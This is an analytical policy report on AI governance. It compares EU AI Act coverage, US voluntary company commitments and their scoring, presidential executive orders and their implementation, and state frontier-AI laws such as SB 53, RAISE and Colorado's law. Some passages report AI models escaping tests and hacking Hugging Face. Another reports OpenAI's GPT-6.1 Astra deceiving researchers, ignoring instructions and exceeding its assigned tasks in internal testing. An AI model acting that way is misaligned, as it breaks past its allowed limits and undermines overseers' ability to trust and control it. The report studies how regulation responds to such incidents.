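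The summer's hacking incidents may have exposed another gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model can be most dangerous at this stage, before its developer has finished making it safe. 张颖 argues that the definition excludes the models that escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models in testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

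People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code of practice partly supports this view, because signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If the Commission opens proceedings and the EU's courts accept its reading, the law already covers such escapes. Otherwise, legislators would have to change the definition, which would take most of a year even at the pace of the Omnibus.

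## Voluntary commitments by AI companies in the United States

American companies made their first joint safety promises to the White House without waiting for legislation. President Biden met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July, those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which were public but not legally binding. They agreed at most 81 days after the meeting, while China's generative AI rules took 126 days to go from draft to taking effect. But the Chinese rules were binding, and the American commitments never had a public draft or a date of legal force.

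### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these promises:

1. Test AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model).
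4. Help outsiders find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that content is AI-generated.
6. Publish what their systems can and can't do, and what people should not use them for.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose new model only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House then changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. Apple joined in July 2024.

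Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also did not say how test results would affect whether they released a model. A company could find that its model helps people make weapons, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for making companies keep their commitments. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the government would use every lever it had but also needed legislation.

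### How well the companies kept their word

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but not for reporting ways to trick a model into helping with misuse. The article's main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher.

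Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough scoring two years after the first commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, where random guessing would give about half. The whole team discussed the rest.

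One of the 30 items comes from a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, which work to prevent misuse of a company's products. A company earned the point if it named such a team and published evidence that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Both included trust and safety checks in their pre-launch process and let the team use a full range of tools against malicious users.

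| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Sharing information | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Marking AI content | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |
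| All 30 items | 52% | 83% | 13% |

OpenAI had the highest total, one item ahead of Anthropic, which scored 80%. Apple had the lowest, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

The conference proceedings version of Wang and colleagues' paper gives slightly different averages. Its results section gives 53.3% overall and 22.9% for model weights, while its abstract gives 54% overall. The lower figures are probably right, because the company scores in that version average about 52.5%, and the average for model weights can't be higher than 21% with eleven companies at zero and none at full marks.

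The scoring is also inconsistent when a promise doesn't apply to a company. Half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got the points for marking such content. Without the four items on marking, the overall average falls to about 46%. But companies that mostly don't develop models didn't automatically get the points for protecting model weights, so some of the eleven zeros are harsh. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret because the company had chosen to let people download some of its most advanced models.

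### What a low score means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reason to keep some details of how they protect model weights secret, because a detailed description could help a thief. But they also promised to report publicly, so a company that publishes nothing has broken that promise, and the average of 64% for public reporting shows that many fell short.

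High scores can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for testing, yet Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article in which a whistleblower said the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. Companies earn points for the kinds of tests they describe, so a hurried test can earn the same point as a careful one. The 92% score for marking AI content also fits poorly with the earlier finding that platforms labelled only about a third of the AI-generated posts in a test.

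Even a company with a perfect score may not have changed its behavior because of the commitments. AI companies already commonly tested their models by attacking them, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with about 43% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Researchers could learn more by comparing what each company published before and after it signed with what similar companies that never signed published over the same period.

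### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, so no single government could have ordered all sixteen to act. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each company also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own limits.

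Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Two of the twelve, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, were not among the original sixteen signatories, so several of those signatories had not published one. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. That standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or named the AI capabilities that would make them pause development.

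These scores cover only the documents. Nobody seems to have scored all the signatories on whether they follow their documents, so the evidence on compliance comes from individual cases. For example, xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to release it.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own framework, and that it had strengthened the protections before release. OpenAI itself set the thresholds, chose the protections and decided that they were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December that its own tests supported the rating. It ran them with the safeguards switched off, so they don't show whether the new protections work.

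### Four voluntary steps in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The launch had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

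A regulator could not easily have matched that speed, because OpenAI had the model, the test results and the power to stop the launch. But the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). No incident had prompted it, he wrote, but he wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the weakest area in the 2025 scoring. Anthropic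 also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models' abilities to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of the six weeks.

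Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead by delaying six weeks, while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise, since other companies keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

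Both companies also give outside evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

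Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR's Chris Painter told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". METR can now look inside a company and publish its findings, but it still can't order the company to change anything.

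The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had more signatories but less content. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

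Congress could have required any of these steps of American companies by passing a law. Under the powers that existed at the time, the position was roughly this:

| Step | Who could have compelled it | Who can check it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No US federal agency; the European Commission could have restricted it in the EU | Anyone can see that it is not on sale, but only OpenAI and those it admits can see the tests | OpenAI |
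| Anthropic delays pretraining | No US federal agency; the EU's power over models not yet on the market is disputed | Anthropic, and perhaps METR's staff | Anthropic |
| Outside assessors | No US federal agency, though the White House has since asked for external auditors by 31 December | Readers of the assessors' reports, apart from redactions | Probably each company, by ending the access |
| Paris Call | Each government that signed, by passing a law at home | Nobody has been given the job | Any signatory |

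The last column shows the main weakness of voluntary action, which is that a company can reverse its decision as quickly as it made it. A competitor's progress would give it a reason to. Amodei himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". As with regional rules, an unnecessary delay would mostly hurt the company that chose it, while a company that dropped its safeguards could harm everybody.

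### Do promises prepare the ground for law or put it off?

The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a temporary measure. At the same time, it announced that it was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments are quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let officials see prototypes of a policy in practice.

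Some later rules resemble the promises. The EU's code of practice echoes the Seoul promise to define in advance which risks are unacceptable, and some American states have since made similar promises binding. The resemblance doesn't prove that the promises led to the laws. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the White House meeting, so the promises could have influenced what the EU's rules required but not the decision to propose them.

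Amodei's second essay also lists principles for AI legislation next to the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. The principles include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). One of the three bills Hashim and colleagues describe would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If it advances, its sponsors can look at what METR's staff could and couldn't find out at Anthropic.

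Critics expected promises to replace law. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments fell far short of several bills then in Congress and could be used to justify slowing them. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants everyone to slow down, was winning the race and preparing to go public.

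More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, as the critics predicted, but this is weak evidence for their view because Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before anyone made promises about AI. The Biden administration issued its executive order three months after the July commitments, so the promises did not stop it from going further. The critics' case is stronger for an administration that doesn't want a law, since it can cite an accord with industry, like the one of September 2026, when others call for legislation.

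Companies would find it harder to use a promise as an excuse if people could see how well they kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. If the first seven companies had done this, Congress could have learned in January 2024 which promises they were already keeping at a cost they could bear and which probably needed a penalty.

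## Presidential orders to US federal agencies

Presidents Biden and Trump both relied on executive orders while AI bills stalled in Congress. An executive order is a centralized directive inside a pluralistic system. It can bind agencies on the day the president signs it, but Congress, the courts and the states can limit its effect.

A president can set agencies' priorities and deadlines and direct how they use powers they already have. The president can also make rules for the AI that the government buys and uses. An executive order can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved, repeal a state law, or put new duties on companies without a statute to support them. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills by executive order because no law allowed it.

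### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) split it into 150 requirements for more than 50 federal bodies. According to HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), 108 of the requirements had deadlines, 94% of them within a year. The researchers suggested that the deadlines were short because many tasks may already have been under way and because a new president might revoke the order.

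Most of the tasks concerned the government itself. For example, 21 of them aimed at hiring and keeping people who understand AI.

The order's strictest part applied to companies and used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government if they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. Some of these requirements overlapped with what companies had promised in July, but reporting was now a legal duty. The order did not give officials the power to stop a model's release.

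The Commerce Department had to start collecting these reports by 28 January 2024. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) confirms that companies sent in test results, training plans and details of their computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

### Who checked the work

The White House announced after 90 days, after 180 days and after a year that agencies had met their deadlines. These announcements depended on what agencies said about their own work, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) makes clear. Stanford HAI looked for separate public evidence:

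| Time since signing | Due tasks that the White House called complete | Tasks that Stanford HAI confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |
| One year | More than 100 | No check |

The first row comes from Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and the second from its *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The Stanford HAI tracker's last status update was in June 2024, so only the government's own statements support the claim about the full year.

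The 52% doesn't mean that agencies ignored the other half. Of the ten remaining tasks, eight were in progress, and the researchers found no clear evidence on only two. There are at least three reasons why a document might be missing:

- **The work is secret.** The Department of Homeland Security held back details of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure, since attackers could use them.
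- **Nobody published the work.** The White House said that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, but Stanford HAI found no trace of it outside the White House's own announcement. A working group is hardly a national secret.
- **Nobody did the work.** From outside, this can look the same as the other two.

The companies' reports are the hardest to assess because Commerce did not reveal their contents. Outsiders couldn't check whether the reports were complete or whether officials acted on them. The White House is the only source for even formal compliance with this duty, and there is no evidence either way on whether any model became safer.

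The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has better access to them than outside researchers do. In September 2024, it reported that agencies had carried out all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements it examined. That supports the White House's account, but these were among the easier tasks, such as setting up a council or a hiring task force.

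### How agencies treated earlier orders

Agencies had done much worse at carrying out the orders of Trump's first term. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and a law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three texts into 45 instructions and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for signs that agencies had followed each one. They counted an instruction as implemented even if the agency had been late.

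| | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These are the counts from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 11 implemented instructions, which doesn't fit its own figure of 27%.

"Unknown" is by far the largest group, so the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 84%. The few clear failures include all four of the Act's deadlines, such as the one for creating a job category for AI specialists, so a law from Congress did no better than an order from the president. Deadlines seem to have helped only a little. In the two orders, agencies had verifiably met 7 of the 22 requirements with a deadline that had passed, and 4 of the 17 without one.

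Lawrence and colleagues found a good way to separate missing documents from missing action for one of the duties. The 2020 order required agencies to publish a list of the ways they used AI. Of 220 agencies, 168 had no such list, but many of them may not have used any AI. The researchers therefore checked 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI. Of these, 23 (47%) had published no list, even though they had uses to report.

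Some of the documents that agencies did publish were uninformative or incomplete. The 2019 order required agencies to describe their powers to regulate AI in a plan, and only 5 of 41 posted one. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the health department listed 11 statutes and 4 planned regulatory actions, yet both count as having complied. The Department of Homeland Security published a list of AI uses that left out the face recognition system its border agency runs for travellers, although that agency had a public website about the system.

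The GAO reported the same weakness a year later, in December 2023. Twenty of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 lists were complete and accurate.

Lawrence and colleagues say agencies did so little mostly because they lacked staff and expertise and their instructions were vague. Nobody had told agencies which of them had to publish a plan. Lawrence and colleagues also mention that officials may put less effort into an order they don't expect to last. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so officials had reason to doubt that it would last.

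Biden's order had clearer tasks and closer attention from the White House, and the Stanford researchers think that public tracking helped. Several agencies published their lists only after the first study came out. The 71% figure covers only tasks that the White House had already declared finished, so it does not show that compliance rose from 27%.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had been in force for 448 days. Three days later he told his advisers to review immediately everything agencies had done under it, according to the order's text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. How much survived depended largely on what else supported each measure:

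| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training and tests | Ended with the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Was still only a proposal when Trump took office |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025 but kept some of the structure, such as a chief AI officer in each agency |
| AI Safety Institute, which tests models | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
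| Agencies' lists of AI uses | Continued |
| Final rule on algorithms in certified health software | Did not end with the order, because the health department needs a new rulemaking to repeal it |

The only general reporting duty on frontier developers was therefore also the easiest part to remove. It had applied for a little under a year. Stanford HAI published *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) on 17 January, three days before the order it assessed was revoked. The study covers how agencies had appointed chief AI officers and planned their compliance.

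Agencies at first neglected the order to list their AI uses, but Congress wrote the duty into a defence law for 2023, and each new administration kept it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes government use of AI as a priority of both parties. By 2025, 41 agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023, according to a summary by the Digital Government Hub (2026). Better reporting probably explains some of that rise. In this area, an order that agencies carried out badly has had more lasting effect than one they carried out fairly well, because Congress and later presidents also wanted the lists.

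### Orders since December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on federal agencies. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and a task force at the Justice Department could then challenge them in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to explain when federal rules might override state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

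The Commerce list and the FTC's guidance were due on 11 March 2026. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Axios reported on 24 April that the agencies had either not finished them or not made them public. Here too, the agencies may have been working on the missing documents. But a state is unlikely to change a law because of a list it hasn't seen, and even a finished list would leave the decision to judges. The order may still have made some state legislators more cautious, though that would be hard to measure.

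The next major order, of 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary review of frontier models described earlier. Officials first test how good a model is at hacking to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order's binding instructions are all for agencies, and Rework, a software company, lists several of them. The federal cybersecurity agency had 30 days to issue new security directives and, with the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen its hiring of security experts. A memo the same month told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

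Nobody seems to have published a line-by-line check of the June order like Stanford HAI's check of Biden's order, so it is unclear whether agencies met these deadlines. Formally, the federal government can now only ask for access to a model. In 2024 it could demand test results, though it had no right to examine the models. The number of companies that cooperate determines which arrangement gives officials more useful information, and there is no public count of them.

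The September order that agencies say "super intelligence" shows how far a president's command reaches, though it is hardly a safety measure. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers agencies' letters, websites and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the legal definition of artificial intelligence is unchanged. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition, but only Congress can put it into the statute.

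### Counting the time in force

Executive orders go from first draft to legal force faster than any other measure in this comparison. Biden's order became binding the day it was made public, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years. But the Act is still in force and the order isn't, so a fair measure of speed should also include how long a requirement applies.

Suppose two governments start work in January 2030 on a duty to report dangerous test results. One issues an order that applies from April 2030, and a new president cancels it in July 2031. The other passes a law that applies from January 2033. By April 2034 both duties have applied for 15 months, and after that the law has applied for longer. But which duty can help depends on when a dangerous model appears, since only the order applies in early 2031 and only the law applies in 2035.

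How long people expect an order to last also affects what they do while it is in force. A company that expects a duty to end after the next election has little reason to build a permanent reporting team, and officials may put off the slow parts of the work.

Quick cancellation is an advantage when an order is a mistake. Trump's administration considered Biden's order a burden on innovation and revoked it in a day. This fits the earlier prediction that a single centre repeals rules fast, but it isn't good evidence that a centre corrects errors. The order ended because the presidency changed hands, and nobody had measured whether the reports were useful or what they cost.

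Biden could have made the reporting duty last longer by having the Commerce Department finish the quarterly rule before Trump's inauguration. The department took more than ten months to propose the rule, which left about four months to finish it. To repeal a finished rule, Trump's officials would have needed either a new rulemaking or help from Congress, which can strike down recent rules by a simple majority. The officials could also have declined to enforce the rule.

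## AI laws of US states and cities

Each US state can pass AI laws without the others' approval, and so can many cities. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 2026. California's legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August, the last day of its session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

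Congress has been slower. Hashim and colleagues described three bills on 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before they release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and stronger state laws would stay in force if any of them passed.

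### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely (the "kill switch") and a yearly outside audit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, one of the main criticisms was that fixed thresholds could become obsolete, covering routine models while missing small ones with dangerous abilities.

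Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening on the state bill, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, he objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems.

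Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, into a transparency measure that drew on their recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The transparency duties took 176 days to go from first public draft to legal force. The CAC took 126 days for its generative AI rules and 186 for its rules on recommendation algorithms. So California's two legislative chambers and a governor with a veto were about as fast as the CAC once they had a text they could all accept. Finding that text took much longer, and the whole process took almost 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047.

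SB 53 was also weaker than earlier proposals, as the theory of veto players would predict. It left out their kill switch and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. It mostly requires large developers to publish documents, such as a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

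*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this modest start. It argues that acting too early can lock in bad policies, that waiting leaves people exposed, and that a transparency law produces the evidence later laws need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

### What New York and Illinois changed

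New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act still sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
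|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Kill switch | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and means of enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But Illinois added the outside audit that advocates had failed to get into the other two. Large developers will need one every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

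California returned to the idea of AI audits in 2026, two years after rejecting it and after other states had taken it up. That September, Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set rules for AI auditors and let the state certify organizations to check AI systems. Newsom called the certification framework the first in the nation, while WilmerHale counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

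The fines under these laws are small. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Such a company may still comply to avoid bad publicity.

### The first rogue AI incidents fell outside the law

SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The law did not require that disclosure. It makes loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Pho reported that state officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the similar escapes Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later did not trigger the law either.

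OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law and extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request was limited to conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that escaped and only copied itself to a rented server might not be covered.

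Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering his own agencies to draft new safety rules, and revived the kill switch he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to people who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that defeated companies' security. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

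At the start of December, Governor Newsom planned another order, which would let agencies prepare to carry out AI laws before the legislature had passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). That could save months between a law's passage and its first enforcement, the stage at which many EU countries lost time. But a governor's order can't change SB 53's definition of an incident, which requires a vote of the legislature.

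The episode fits the prediction that systems with many vetoes find their mistakes early and fix them slowly. The gap was obvious within weeks but was still there in December. New York and Illinois may now have the same gap. Their legislators had already passed their laws when OpenAI disclosed the hack, and if their definitions of an incident are as close to California's as MultiState suggests, the next such escape could go unreported in all three states. This is the drawback of copying shown in the earlier calculation with correlated regions.

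There is no known enforcement of SB 53 in its first eleven months. Only the attorney general can bring a case, as McGuireWoods (2025) notes, and investigations can stay secret for a long time, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that there are no investigations or that companies are complying. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymized summary of incidents in 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list basic questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

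### Colorado's broader law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that make or use these systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that use them would also have to assess the risks and tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

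Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. Two years after Polis signed it, the law was therefore still not in effect. It remained in dispute in 2026, partly because President Trump had singled it out in his order against state AI laws, and there is no known enforcement of it.

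The postponement of Colorado's law resembles that of the EU's high-risk rules, and probably has some of the same causes. SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers, which had already promised to produce much of what it requires them to publish. Colorado's law covers banks, landlords, hospitals and employers, many of which had never dealt with AI regulation and had little idea what reasonable care would involve. California and Colorado each have a legislature and a governor with a veto, so the number of vetoes can't explain why only one of the laws took effect on time.

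### New York City's law on hiring software

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. A council member sponsored it in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge of the law, proposed its first rules in September 2022. After revisions and two delays, enforcement began on 5 July 2023, a date CIO Dive had reported in advance. The process took more than three years, about as long as the EU took to bring the whole AI Act from proposal into force.

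The law applies to software that scores or ranks candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An employer that uses such a tool has to do three things:

1. Pay an independent auditor to test the tool for racial and sex bias every year.
2. Post a summary of the results on its website.
3. Tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates *impact ratios*. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75 (30 divided by 40). In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

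### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues checked compliance less than four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
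|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

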